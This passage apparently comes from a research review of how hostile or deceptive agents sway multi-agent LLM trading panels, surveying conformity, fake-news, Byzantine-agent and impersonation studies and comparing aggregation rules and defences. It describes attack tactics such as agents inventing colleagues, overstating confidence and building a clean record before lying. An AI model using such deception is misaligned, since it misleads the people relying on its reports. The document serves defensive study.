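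This separation is imperfect because an argument for selling usually makes its conclusion clear even without a final line that says SELL. Differences in length are another complication. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) showed GPT-4o wrong answers in versions ranging from a bare position to plausible reasoning about the question, and it acknowledges that these versions differ in length and other surface features as well as content.

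Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers. On Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes made in debate were already settled once the agent had read the other agents' messages, before it had written any reasoning. When agents reconsidered alone, the figure was 22.3%. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.4% against 35.4%. A manager may therefore reach a decision as it reads the reports and then write an explanation to justify it, which is another reason to test its decisions rather than its explanations.

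The claimed source of a signal matters even when the content does not change. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced all three of their models more than professional status did. The same text also influenced a model differently when they attributed it to that model instead of to another agent. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models no arguments and told them only how many friends, experts or other language models had answered yes or no. These answers were right half the time, so they carried no information. The paper reports that human experts still mattered more to the models than other language models did.

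Peers labelled as authorities can also weaken a model's confidence in a correct answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), that confidence fell by an average of 0.27 points when one such peer endorsed a wrong answer, and by 0.60 when three did. An attacker can easily use a famous investor's name if the system lets it choose the name beside its signal, as the older ai-hedge-fund does. An attacker can just as easily claim a false record of accurate forecasts, unless the software calculates the record itself.

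A false claim may sway a language model without a named source. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, one line containing a wrong answer swayed the model in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when a named speaker gave the answer. Repeating the unattributed line six times lowered its rate to 74.7%, while using six different speakers raised the rate for named sources to 62.7%. Repeating a claim therefore does not always strengthen its effect, but it may help an attacker if several honest analysts restate a false claim and the manager treats each as a separate speaker.

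### The effect of credibility cues

Wang and Saxena tested how the wording of false news affects an agent's decision. They took five false stories, each about one stock, changed one feature of the phrasing at a time, and ran each version five times. In its original form, a story about the arrest of a chief executive changed the agent's decision in all five runs. It changed the decision in none after the researchers removed the source cues, a mention of federal investigators or of a trading halt. Removing the urgency cues, such as "BREAKING" and "this morning", had the same effect. The story still claimed that the chief executive had been arrested.

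The same experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of confident language in trading. Adding a hedge such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" to the stories reduced their success by 60% to 80%. Changing a story's length had little effect.

The fall to 0% comes from one story about one stock, and repeating the test five times at a low temperature adds little evidence. Some of the cues are also informative. A trading halt would be evidence that an exchange had taken the story seriously, and "this morning" is a reason to think the market may not have reacted yet. An agent may be sensible to ignore an undated, unsourced rumour, although it cannot check the version with a date and a source.

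The experiment also didn't test colleagues' reports, since a single agent read news items. A manager might give more weight to an unsourced claim from its own analyst, or less if it expects analysts to cite evidence. Even in news, source cues don't always matter. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which false articles misled language-model forecasters equally well whichever publisher the articles named.

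### One deceptive agent among seven

The most detailed evidence on reports written by other agents comes from outside finance. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a Mixture-of-Agents system in which three agents write reports, three more read those reports and write their own, and a final model, the aggregator, synthesises the last three.

One task used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passage, much as a portfolio manager may not see the evidence behind its analysts' reports. The six other agents argued for an answer without naming it. Honest agents knew the right answer. A "promoter" received a wrong answer and argued for it in good faith, while an "opposer" also attacked the right answer and could invent evidence. The table shows the aggregator's accuracy when one agent in the second layer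 was deceptive and the other six agents could all read the whole passage.

| Aggregator | All honest | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

The larger aggregators resisted a one-sided argument well but were less resistant to an attack on the right answer. A simple majority vote would have done better than any of them, because two of the three agents reporting to the aggregator knew the right answer to every question.

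Accuracy fell much more when Wolf and colleagues gave each agent a different part of the passage. With Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator, one opposer that ignored the other agents' work cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The aggregator scored 37.9% with no reports and no passage. Leaving out the opposer's report raised accuracy by 45 points, even though the aggregator then also lost that agent's part of the passage.

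A trading panel is closer to this version because its analysts usually study different evidence. But its honest analysts do not know the right answer, and their disagreements could make a deceiver harder to detect.

The other task was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 general questions with answers from an older GPT-4. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of comparisons when it worked alone and 49.2% when it was the aggregator for a panel of honest agents. With one deceptive agent on the panel, it won 37.9%, which erased the panel's whole benefit. Here the aggregator could see the full question and draw on its own knowledge. Larger aggregators gave better answers, but the deceptive agent lowered their scores about as much as it lowered those of smaller ones. None of these tests varied a stated confidence level, so they measure the effect of persuasive prose.

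### Disruption and invented colleagues

A hostile agent can also do damage without persuading anyone. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on four-agent systems in five fields, including finance, using ten models. In one attack, a Byzantine agent gives false, inconsistent or nonsensical output. In another, two agents with similar jobs contradict each other to derail the task. Each model faced 50 cases of each attack. The table shows the range of success rates across the models.

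| How the agents work together | Byzantine agent | Contradicting agents |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agent plans and delegates | 20–60% | 4–18% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 26–66% | 16–32% |
| Each agent chooses who goes next | 28–70% | 4–32% |

A lead agent seems to help against contradictions, perhaps because it keeps track of the task. But Kavathekar and colleagues recorded no refusals in the contradiction test with a lead agent. When the attack failed, it was because the system tried to carry out the harmful task and couldn't. The lower success rates do not show that two hostile agents are less dangerous than one, because the attacks had different aims. An attack counted as successful if it led to a derailed or harmful task, so the results are little evidence of how a manager weighs one extreme signal among several honest ones.

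Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, exploited conformity, models' tendency to adopt an answer that others seem to share. They compromised one of four debating agents and made it give a wrong answer, claim high confidence and special standing, and fake messages from two more agents who agreed with it. The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of maths problems, and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. All four percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each test set may have had as few as 15 questions.

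The attack combined confidence, status and invented colleagues, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. It does show that some message formats let one agent pose as several. A hostile analyst might do this if it writes free text for a shared discussion, but it cannot if it can fill in only a signal and a confidence level.

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar found that the order and format of other agents' answers affect how strongly a model conforms. Cui and Du cite this finding as their reason for always attacking the first of the four agents, so their results include whatever advantage that position gives. A tester would still have to measure how much report order affects a portfolio manager.

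### When a manager discounts an extreme signal

A language model can detect that the report behind a signal lacks evidence, contradicts other data or concerns the wrong company, whereas a mean counts a signal of -1 even if the report is absurd. This is the best argument for using a language model as the manager, and it has some experimental support.

When Wang and Saxena showed their agent false news that named a different company, it changed its decision in only 7% of cases. When the false news was about the right company, the success rates on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 depended heavily on the kind of story. The table breaks down these rates, which were measured on five stocks with three repeats.

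| False news | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false event | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| A change of mood, without facts | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| A fake panel of indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| One claim from several apparent sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |

GPT-4o never acted on the fake indicators or the fake agreement between sources. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the model detecting that they contradicted the genuine indicators in its prompt. The false event contradicted nothing the model could check, and it nearly always worked. The explicit adversarial label on these items may have made them easier to reject.

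GPT-5's results suggest that resistance to misleading signals does not simply improve with newer models. GPT-5 resisted the false event better than GPT-4o did, but it acted on the fake indicators in 60% of cases. Its resistance to the false event also depended on whether it already owned the stock. It never acted on the event for the two stocks it did not own, but for the three it owned, the event changed its decision in 33% to 100% of cases.

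Debate can also correct a confident mistake. *CRAwDAD* records 577 cases in which discussion corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. However, that model was honest and could change its answer, while a hostile agent would not. Cui and Du observed that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were more likely than other models to keep their initial answer when their peers disagreed. This tendency would not help a portfolio manager that reads the reports before forming a view, because it would have no initial answer to keep.

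A manager's judgement can be valuable when nobody is attacking. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) measured a trading system's recorded decisions against later prices. Buying what the analysts rated a buy returned 1.3%, while the portfolio manager's chosen weights returned 15.4%. However, the manager only matched the market index, and its portfolio was 93% invested, so much of the difference may come from holding more stock in a rising market. The analysts were also honest, so the result is evidence that the manager can combine weak signals but doesn't show whether it can resist false ones.

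To discount an unsupported signal, the manager must also have access to the evidence behind it. A manager that receives only signals and confidences, as in the March 2025 design of ai-hedge-fund, can detect that a SELL at 95 confidence disagrees with five mild BUYs, but it cannot tell a hostile agent from an honest analyst who has found an accounting fraud. A tester can check whether a manager makes this distinction by pairing each hostile signal with an equally extreme honest one that has good evidence behind it. If the manager rejects both, it is ignoring outliers and will also miss well-founded warnings.

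## Whether a larger panel dilutes the hostile agent

No published experiment appears to have added one extreme, highly confident agent to a portfolio manager's panel and then varied the number of honest analysts. The closest trading studies each kept the number of analysts at three. Na and colleagues attacked one or two of their analysts, while Sua and colleagues varied the number of coordinators above theirs. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which language models answer quiz questions, settle on a number or choose a medicine. It suggests that adding honest agents dilutes a hostile agent's influence only under certain conditions.

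### The argument for dilution

In a mean of n honest signals and one hostile signal, the hostile signal has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so its influence shrinks as honest analysts join. A language-model manager doesn't assign fixed weights to the reports, but the same reasoning applies if it gives them roughly equal attention.

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) model the influence of a hostile agent that never revises its opinion. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people in a group revise their opinions. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its starting opinion, its current opinion and the opinions it hears from others. The group's average opinion eventually settles at a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions, and the hostile agent's weight in that average measures its influence.

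Let N be the number of members, including the hostile one. Let w be the share of attention that each honest agent gives the hostile agent, and let ψ be the pull of other agents' opinions compared with an honest agent's own starting view, from 0 to 1. If every agent hears every other, the hostile agent's share of the result is:

share = 1/N + w(N - 1)ψ / [N(1 - ψ(1 - w))]

The first term is the hostile agent's own share of the average, and the second is the influence it gains by persuading the others. The table applies the formula with ψ at 0.5. In the first case, honest agents divide their attention equally. In the second, the hostile agent always gets 40% of their attention, perhaps because its messages are more striking. The last column uses a separate formula for a hostile agent at the hub, through which all the group's messages pass. A compromised portfolio manager would be in that position.

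| Honest agents | Equal attention | Always 40% of attention | Hostile agent at the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 46% | 63% |
| 5 | 31% | 40% | 58% |
| 7 | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| 20 | 9% | 32% | 52% |
| No limit | 0% | 29% | 50% |

Dilution therefore depends on whether the hostile agent's share of attention falls as the panel grows. Sua and colleagues' coordinator gave the poisoned social analyst more than an equal share on a panel of three, but they tested only that panel size, so their results don't show whether the share would fall on a larger one.

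If the manager reports a number, a tester can calculate the hostile agent's effective weight by dividing the shift in the combined signal by the distance between the hostile signal and the honest mean. For example, if a signal of -1 moves the result from +0.20 to -0.04, the weight is 0.24/1.2, or 20%. Repeating the measurement on larger panels shows whether the weight falls roughly as 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of honest agents, or stays the same.

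In this model, if honest agents have no lasting attachment to their starting opinions, a single agent that never changes its signal eventually pulls the whole group to its position. Adding honest members slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose twenty honest analysts start at +0.2, and in each round they update to a signal that is half their own current one and half the mean of the others'. A hostile agent that stays at -1 pulls them down to -0.07 in ten rounds, which is a SELL under the thresholds used earlier. Averaging all 21 starting signals once would have given +0.14, a BUY.

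Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, using 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing software tools. They gave one agent a wrong answer and told it to defend that answer and rebut the others for ten rounds. The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that this attacker moved from a right answer to a wrong one, counting only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attack. In groups of six, the rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% when all the agents heard one another, and 24% when the attacker could reach the others only through an honest hub, the arrangement most like an analyst reporting to a manager.

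Increasing the group from four agents to eight, with one attacker in each, generally lowered the attacker's success rate across five model families. The extra agents helped less when the attacker was at the hub, as the formula predicts. This is the best experimental evidence for dilution, but it covers only three to seven honest agents and measures how many individual agents changed their answers, not whether the group's decision changed. The honest agents also started with the right answer, whereas honest analysts often disagree and may all be wrong.

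The theory's equations fit well, accounting for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated opinions, depending on the language model and the task, even though the agents did not calculate anything with them. Susceptibility varied widely between language models. In one comparison without any defence, the attack success rate was 9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 49% for Ministral-3-14B.

### When the panel cannot agree

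Dilution affects which decision a panel reaches, but a panel whose members must agree may not reach one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposal with a reason and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the members vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement is valid if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. Agreement should be easy because no agent has a reason to prefer any number.

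Even without an attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Telling Qwen3-14B agents that malicious agents might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were present.

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even a single Byzantine agent made the rate of valid agreement collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and agreement on an invalid number remained rare. Each setting had only 25 runs, so even a setting with no successes could have a true success rate of up to 13%.

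The lack of corrupted agreements offers limited reassurance, because Berdoz and colleagues told the Byzantine agents to prevent agreement and counted a missed deadline as a win for them. An agent promoting a particular number might have behaved differently. The experiment also does not test dilution, because the researchers varied the size of the honest group only in runs without an attacker. Those runs do show that extra honest members can make agreement harder.

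The two failures harm a trading desk in different ways. If a hostile agent corrupts the agreed value, the desk places a wrong order and the log shows an ordinary unanimous decision. If it prevents agreement, the damage depends on what the software does next. Defaulting to HOLD may only make the fund miss a few purchases, but it also stops the fund from selling a collapsing stock. An attacker who can choose when to block a decision could sell before the fund does. If the software falls back on one agent's view, the attacker only needs to compromise that agent. A system like AlphaAgents, whose analysts keep talking until they agree, could also run up the cost of model calls while the price moves.

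A timeout is at least easy to detect if the log records it separately from a deliberate HOLD. Neither produces an order, so a tester should count the two separately. Panels that decide by vote or formula do not have this problem because they always produce a result.

Vetoes have a similar weakness. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) built a financial assistant with seven specialist agents and a fixed final gate that rejects a request if any required specialist vetoes it. Each extra specialist with a veto gives an attacker another way to block a legitimate transaction, but it also adds an obstacle to getting a bad one approved. Whether a larger panel is safer under this rule therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to cause an action or prevent one.

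### Persuasion in larger debates

A group can also agree readily on the wrong answer. In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues put one adversarial agent into debates between language models. The agent used coherent, confident but misleading arguments instead of hidden instructions. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or debate rounds did not reliably prevent this, and neither did simple defences written into the prompts.

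This does not necessarily conflict with Abedini and colleagues' result, because a measure that often helps can still be unreliable. An added honest agent dilutes the attack only until it accepts the false argument, after which it can help spread it. Extra rounds give honest agents more chances to find the error, but also give the attacker more chances to persuade them. In the calculation with twenty analysts, the panel would still buy after one round but sell after ten.

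Kraidia and colleagues also found that two common ways of improving a model's answers can help the attacker. One is to draft several arguments and send the best. The other is retrieval, in which the agent looks up documents to support its argument. Retrieval could make a flawed argument more credible even when the documents were poor, so a trading firm that gives every analyst a search tool may also help a compromised analyst persuade the others.

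The effect of panel size is also hard to separate from the effect of the hostile agent's position. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* describes a test in which an advisor tries to mislead a team leader, and lists the number and order of agents as one of four major influences on the results. Adding a member can change how many messages come before and after the hostile one, so the tester should randomise the hostile agent's position at every panel size.

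### More than one hostile agent

Several hostile agents can have more influence together than the sum of their individual weights, because they can appear to confirm one another. Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) tested this in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* with an AI doctor that chooses a medicine after hearing from assistant agents. The assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment, citing vague safety concerns and changes in protocol.

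The researchers first compared two, four and six assistants. When they told the doctor to respect the majority opinion, four or six assistants changed its prescription but two did not. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern. That comparison used single questions, so it is weak evidence for any particular threshold. Another version of the doctor gave the same results, but only because its program made it accept the assistants' advice once more than three agreed. A third version, which reasoned without instructions about consensus, prescribed wrongly even with two assistants.

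In the main test, four hostile assistants faced the doctor on 50 questions, and the attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time for all three versions. These figures probably overstate the effect of the attack. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the guideline answer as a success, including the right medicine at the wrong dose. The doctor without consensus instructions often made that kind of error, and might have done so even with no assistants. The setup they describe has no honest assistants to contradict the hostile ones, so it cannot show whether an honest majority would have helped.

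The study is still a useful warning about telling a portfolio manager to follow consensus, because the manager may treat three coordinated reports as confirmation even if they all come from one attacker. A test with one hostile agent would miss that effect, so testers whose threat model includes several hostile agents should also have them support the same false claim.

The number of hostile agents may matter less if the system can recognise their messages and give them less weight. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tested a filter that scores how trustworthy each message is, in groups of four agents with one, two or three compromised. Even with three compromised, the filter's detection rate stayed above 70% for every type of attack. Attacks that intercept messages between agents succeeded less than 25% of the time.

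### A fixed number or a fixed fraction

Enlarging the panel does not make a plain mean safer if the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the members. People who claim that larger panels are safer usually assume that the number of hostile agents stays the same as the panel grows. In the running example, honest signals average +0.2 and hostile ones are -1, so the combined signal is 0.2 minus 1.2 times the hostile fraction. The system buys if that fraction is below 12.5% and sells if it is above about 21%, regardless of the panel's size.

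Enlarging a voting panel can make the problem worse. Suppose each honest analyst independently votes BUY 60% of the time, hostile agents always vote SELL, and a BUY needs a majority of all members. The table shows how often the panel buys.

| Members in total | None hostile | One hostile | One in five hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 48% | 48% |
| 25 | 85% | 79% | 42% |

The larger panel recovers most of its ability to buy if only one member is hostile, but it buys less often than the small panel if one in five members is. In that case, honest members make up 80% of the panel and on average 60% of them vote BUY, so the average share of BUY votes is 48%. This is below half, and a larger panel is more likely to decide in line with its average vote.

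Whether to assume a fixed number or a fixed fraction of malicious analysts depends on how the attacker gets in. Someone who steals access to one analyst controls only that one, even if the panel grows. A fixed fraction is more realistic if the operator installs analysts from a marketplace where some share are malicious, or if a proportion of the analysts use the same compromised software.

In an intermediate case, every agent has the same small chance of being hostile. If that chance is 5% and the cases are independent, a panel of three has at least one hostile member 14% of the time, a panel of ten 40% and a panel of twenty 64%. One hostile signal among twenty usually does little harm if the panel takes a plain mean, but if any member can veto a trade or stall the discussion, every added member makes a blocked decision more likely.

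The experiments differ in what they hold fixed, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Hostile share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | Three to seven honest agents, with one hostile | 25% down to 12.5% |
| Berdoz and colleagues | One to four hostile agents, with eight honest | 11% up to 33% |
| *To trust or not to trust* | One to three compromised agents in a group of four | 25% up to 75% |
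| Bashir and colleagues | Two to six hostile assistants advising one doctor | All of the assistants |

Of these, only the first tests dilution in the usual sense. The others measure what happens as an attacker controls more agents, so they cannot be used to work out how many honest analysts an operator should add.

### Copies of one model and shared inputs

Honest analysts can dilute a hostile signal even if they are all copies of one model. In a plain mean, ten copies that all report +0.2 reduce the hostile agent's weight to 1/11, just as ten different analysts would. But if the copies all read the same false or misleading claim, they are likely to all accept it, so they offer little protection against it.

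In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested voting on maths questions corrupted with random punctuation or spelling mistakes. They put each question to the same model up to 25 times and took the most common answer, repeating the test with six fairly small models and four sets of questions. None of the voters was hostile, but they all read the same corrupted text.

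Increasing the number of voters from one to 25 raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%, and most of the gain came from the first five. But the attack success rate, the share of correct answers that the corruption turned into wrong ones, stayed almost the same. For spelling mistakes taken from Wikipedia's edit history, the rate was typically above 10% even with 25 voters.

One of their examples corrupts a question about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the corrupted version, "with four" became "Width four", among other mistakes, and the model left out those four eggs and gave her income as $26 instead of $18. Voting removes errors that differ from voter to voter, but if the same misspelling leads most copies of the model to leave out the eggs, the wrong answer wins. Alavi and colleagues call this the "Consensus Paradox".

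On the two easier sets of questions, however, the attack's success rate fell as voters were added. Larger groups solve more of the hard questions, and those answers may be easier to spoil, which could hide some of the benefit of voting. Spelling mistakes are a mild form of corruption, because a careful reader can usually recover the original meaning. An analyst can't recover the truth from a fabricated news story in the same way, so extra voters may help even less.

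How much a larger panel helps depends on whether its analysts respond independently. Suppose a false story misleads any one analyst 30% of the time. If the analysts respond independently, the story misleads a majority of five in 16% of cases and a majority of 25 in under 2%. If they are copies that always respond alike, it misleads the whole panel 30% of the time, whatever its size.

Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. The correction for correlated decisions in a test also works for correlated analysts. When a mean combines the signals of n analysts whose errors have a correlation of r, they are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n - 1)r) independent analysts. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty analysts are equivalent to about three independent ones, and no panel of any size is equivalent to more than 3.3. Adding another copy of an analyst that reads the same feed dilutes a hostile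 agent's weight somewhat but gives very little protection against a false headline.

*HARP*, by Rahman and colleagues, provides some evidence from finance. It compares attacks on one specialist, on several colluding specialists and on the context that the specialists share. Corrupting the shared context succeeded most often. Compromising a single specialist produced the most "amplification", which is the harm across the whole system divided by the harm at the point of attack. That ranking is partly due to how amplification is calculated, because an attack on several agents starts with more harm in the denominator.

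The problem extends beyond a single panel. Wang and Saxena argue that language-model trading agents reduce the diversity of the market, since their instructions differ only slightly. A false post could then lead agents at many firms to trade in the same direction. Their trades would supply the volume that a manipulator has to generate to raise the price in a traditional pump-and-dump scheme.

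## Choosing an aggregation rule and limiting the damage

Every aggregation rule depends on someone controlling who can send signals. In the earlier example with five honest analysts, an attacker needed four hostile agents to turn the median into a SELL. If anyone can join the panel, the attacker can add those four. A designer should therefore decide who may join before choosing a rule.

### Who may join the panel

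The simplest control is a fixed list of analysts that only the operator can change. For each decision, the software accepts one signal from each listed analyst and rejects everything else, including second signals and values outside the permitted range. The software should also fill in the name beside each signal, because an analyst that writes its own name can pose as a famous investor or as several colleagues.

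The manager's software also needs proof of where each signal came from. The program that runs an analyst can sign the signal with a secret cryptographic key, and the manager's software can check the signature before counting the signal. The signature should cover the stock and the date, or an attacker could resend last week's genuine SELL signal. The key should never appear in the language model's prompt, because an attacker may be able to get the model to reveal it.

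A signature proves who sent a signal but not that the sender is honest, because an analyst with hijacked instructions still signs with a valid key. The operator can make hijacking harder by recording a fingerprint of each analyst's approved model, instructions and tools, and refusing to run any other version. This would catch an attacker who rewrites an analyst's stored objective, but not false news, which can mislead an analyst that is running exactly as approved.

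One party may also supply several analysts under different names, each with its own valid key. The operator can keep this from multiplying the party's influence by giving each supplier one vote. The same method works for analysts that read the same feed. The software averages the signals within each group and then combines the groups. But if nine analysts read one feed and a tenth reads another, weighting the two groups equally raises the tenth analyst's share from 10% to 50%. A group with a single member should therefore count for less than a larger one.

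### Six rules compared

The table compares the main rules as defences, assuming that the operator controls membership and the software enforces the scales.

| Rule | What it resists | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | False claims of confidence | Little, since every signal counts | The panel is small or the decision is close |
| Median | A signal of any size from one agent | The strength of all but the middle signals | Honest analysts split into two camps |
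| Trimmed mean | As many extreme signals as it trims from each end | Honest signals at the extremes | Hostile agents outnumber the signals trimmed |
| Quorum vote | Trades with too little honest support | Missed trades | The attacker wants to prevent a trade |
| Weights from past accuracy | Newcomers and consistently poor analysts | Years of records | The attacker behaves well until the attack |
| Language-model manager | Absurd or contradictory reports | Many test runs, and decisions that vary | The manager cannot check a persuasive report |

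A quorum vote allows a trade only if a set number of members support it. To guarantee k honest votes behind every trade on a panel that may contain f hostile members, the quorum has to be k + f. An operator who wants three honest votes and allows for one hostile agent therefore needs a quorum of four. The higher quorum also blocks many trades. If five honest analysts each vote BUY 60% of the time, independently, at least three of them do so on 68% of stocks, but at least four do on only 34%. If the hostile agent never votes BUY, raising the quorum from three to four would therefore halve the number of purchases. A quorum suits a fund that loses little by doing nothing, but is a poor choice for deciding whether to sell a collapsing stock.

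An aggregation rule can weight each analyst by its past accuracy instead of its stated confidence. For independent analysts choosing between two options, the best weight is the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p), where p is the analyst's chance of being right. An accuracy of 60% gives a weight of 0.41, and one of 90% gives 2.20. One analyst with a 90% record therefore outweighs five with 60% records, whose weights total 2.03. An attacker could build such a record by giving honest signals on easy decisions and lying only when the stakes are high. Capping each weight, for example at twice the panel's median weight, would limit what the attacker gains.

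An analyst's record also takes a long time to become good evidence of skill. Showing that an analyst is right 55% of the time rather than 50% takes about 780 independent forecasts, or just over three years of daily decisions on one stock. Until then, much of the difference between analysts' weights is due to luck. New analysts should start with no weight while the software records their signals. If they started with an average weight, an analyst with a bad record could regain influence by rejoining under a new name.

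A language-model manager is the only one of the six options that can read an analyst's reasons, but it is also the hardest to test. A designer can get some of the benefit of reading those reasons by having software compute the decision with a fixed rule and using a language model only to identify claims in the reports that contradict other evidence or have no support. If an attacker fools that model, a bad signal keeps its ordinary weight but gains no extra weight.

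### The analyst who is right alone

Robust rules reduce the influence of outliers, including an honest analyst who has found something the others missed. Suppose four analysts report +0.2 with a confidence of 0.6. The fifth has found that the company invented much of its revenue, and reports -1 with a confidence of 1.0. The buy and sell thresholds are still +0.05 and -0.05.

| Rule | Combined result | Decision |
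|---|---|---|
| Median | +0.20 | BUY |
| Mean trimmed by one at each end | +0.20 | BUY |
| Majority vote | 4 to 1 | BUY |
| Plain mean | -0.04 | HOLD |
| Confidence-weighted mean | -0.15 | SELL |

The confidence-weighted mean is the easiest of these rules to attack, but it is also the only one that sells the fraudulent stock. A hostile agent could send the same entry about a sound company, and the panel would then sell that stock by mistake. Switching to one of the other rules would prevent this, but the panel would then fail to sell the fraudulent stock.

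Ignoring a correct warning can cost far more than heeding a false one. Suppose the stock falls 50% if the warning is right and rises 1% if it is wrong. Heeding every such warning is then profitable on average as long as more than one in 51 is right, which is an argument against deleting outliers. But an attacker can send any number of false warnings, so the accuracy of past warnings is no guide during an attack.

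A better response is to treat sharp dissent as a reason to investigate. The software could do this in five steps:

1. It flags any signal that differs from the median of the others by more than a set amount, such as 0.8, whatever the stated confidence.
2. It delays the order or reduces its size until a fixed deadline.
3. It asks the dissenting analyst for a specific claim and a reference, such as a page in a company filing.
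4. A separate checker fetches the document from its original publisher, without using the analyst's copy or the panel's news feed.
5. If the document supports the claim, every analyst receives it and the panel decides again. If it contradicts the claim, the software drops the signal for that decision and records the failure. If the question is still open at the deadline, a person decides or the fund trades a smaller amount.

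A hostile agent could exploit this procedure by dissenting every day, which would delay every order. Each analyst should therefore be able to trigger only a limited number of investigations, and fewer after each claim that proves false. The procedure also favours warnings that rest on a document. An analyst who suspects fraud from an odd pattern in the accounts may have no single page to cite, so a missing reference should leave the question open rather than count as proof of a lie.

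The checker needs evidence from outside the text of the claim. Wang and Saxena argue that no defence based only on content can distinguish a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest from a genuine one in the same form. They think a defence can do so by using the report's origin or the agent's own market data. For instance, if a stock is trading normally an hour after a supposed arrest, the report is less likely to be true.

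### Weighting agents by probed confidence

Two recent methods try to let a group of language models identify its reliable members. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), which measures each agent's confidence in one of two ways. The simpler way is to ask the agent to state its confidence, from 0 to 1, with its answer. The other is to estimate confidence from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing.

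The hidden-state version takes these numbers from one chosen layer of the model and averages them over all the words of the answer. It compresses the average to 256 values and passes them to a simple classifier, which the researchers trained on answers they had already marked right or wrong. The classifier's output serves as the agent's confidence. On new questions, the classifier told right answers from wrong ones 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and task.

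First, each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The system then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which only one was honest. With hidden-state confidence, the number of agents with the right answer rose from one to all seven when every agent heard every other, both on maths problems and on questions about whether a request is safe to answer. In sparser networks, many agents stayed wrong, but the group's final choice was right every time. The equivalent in a portfolio manager would be one correct analyst persuading six mistaken colleagues.

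But the test was much easier than defending a trading panel from attack. The six "malicious" agents were weaker models that gave their own answers, and none lied about its confidence or tried to promote a particular answer. Each task had ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. The results therefore do not show that the method can beat the Byzantine bound.

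Using stated confidence worked less well even in this test. In the fully connected group, it raised accuracy from 70% to 90% on maths but only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions. In a star network with a faulty agent at the centre, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 17% to 4%.

The two-stage rule is dangerous if an agent can choose its own confidence, because that agent can then determine the outcome. Suppose six honest analysts say BUY with a confidence of 0.8 and one hostile analyst says SELL with 1.0. Every honest analyst hears from a neighbour with higher confidence and switches, so the final record shows a unanimous decision to sell.

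Reading hidden states closes this gap only if the operator runs the models. An outside supplier could report false values, and many commercial models do not expose their hidden states. Even on the operator's own machines, a classifier trained on honest mistakes may not detect a deliberate lie. Training one for trading would also be difficult, because profits and losses do not reliably show whether an analysis was good, so nobody can label the training examples reliably.

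### Letting each agent filter the others

Self-Anchored Consensus, which Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, designed partly in response to CP-WBFT, ignores the confidence that a sender claims. Each agent judges the others' answers for itself, as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
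3. It scores every answer it receives, using its own model.
4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the lowest, up to a maximum of F.
5. It revises its answer in light of those that remain and their scores.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, which was six in the tests.

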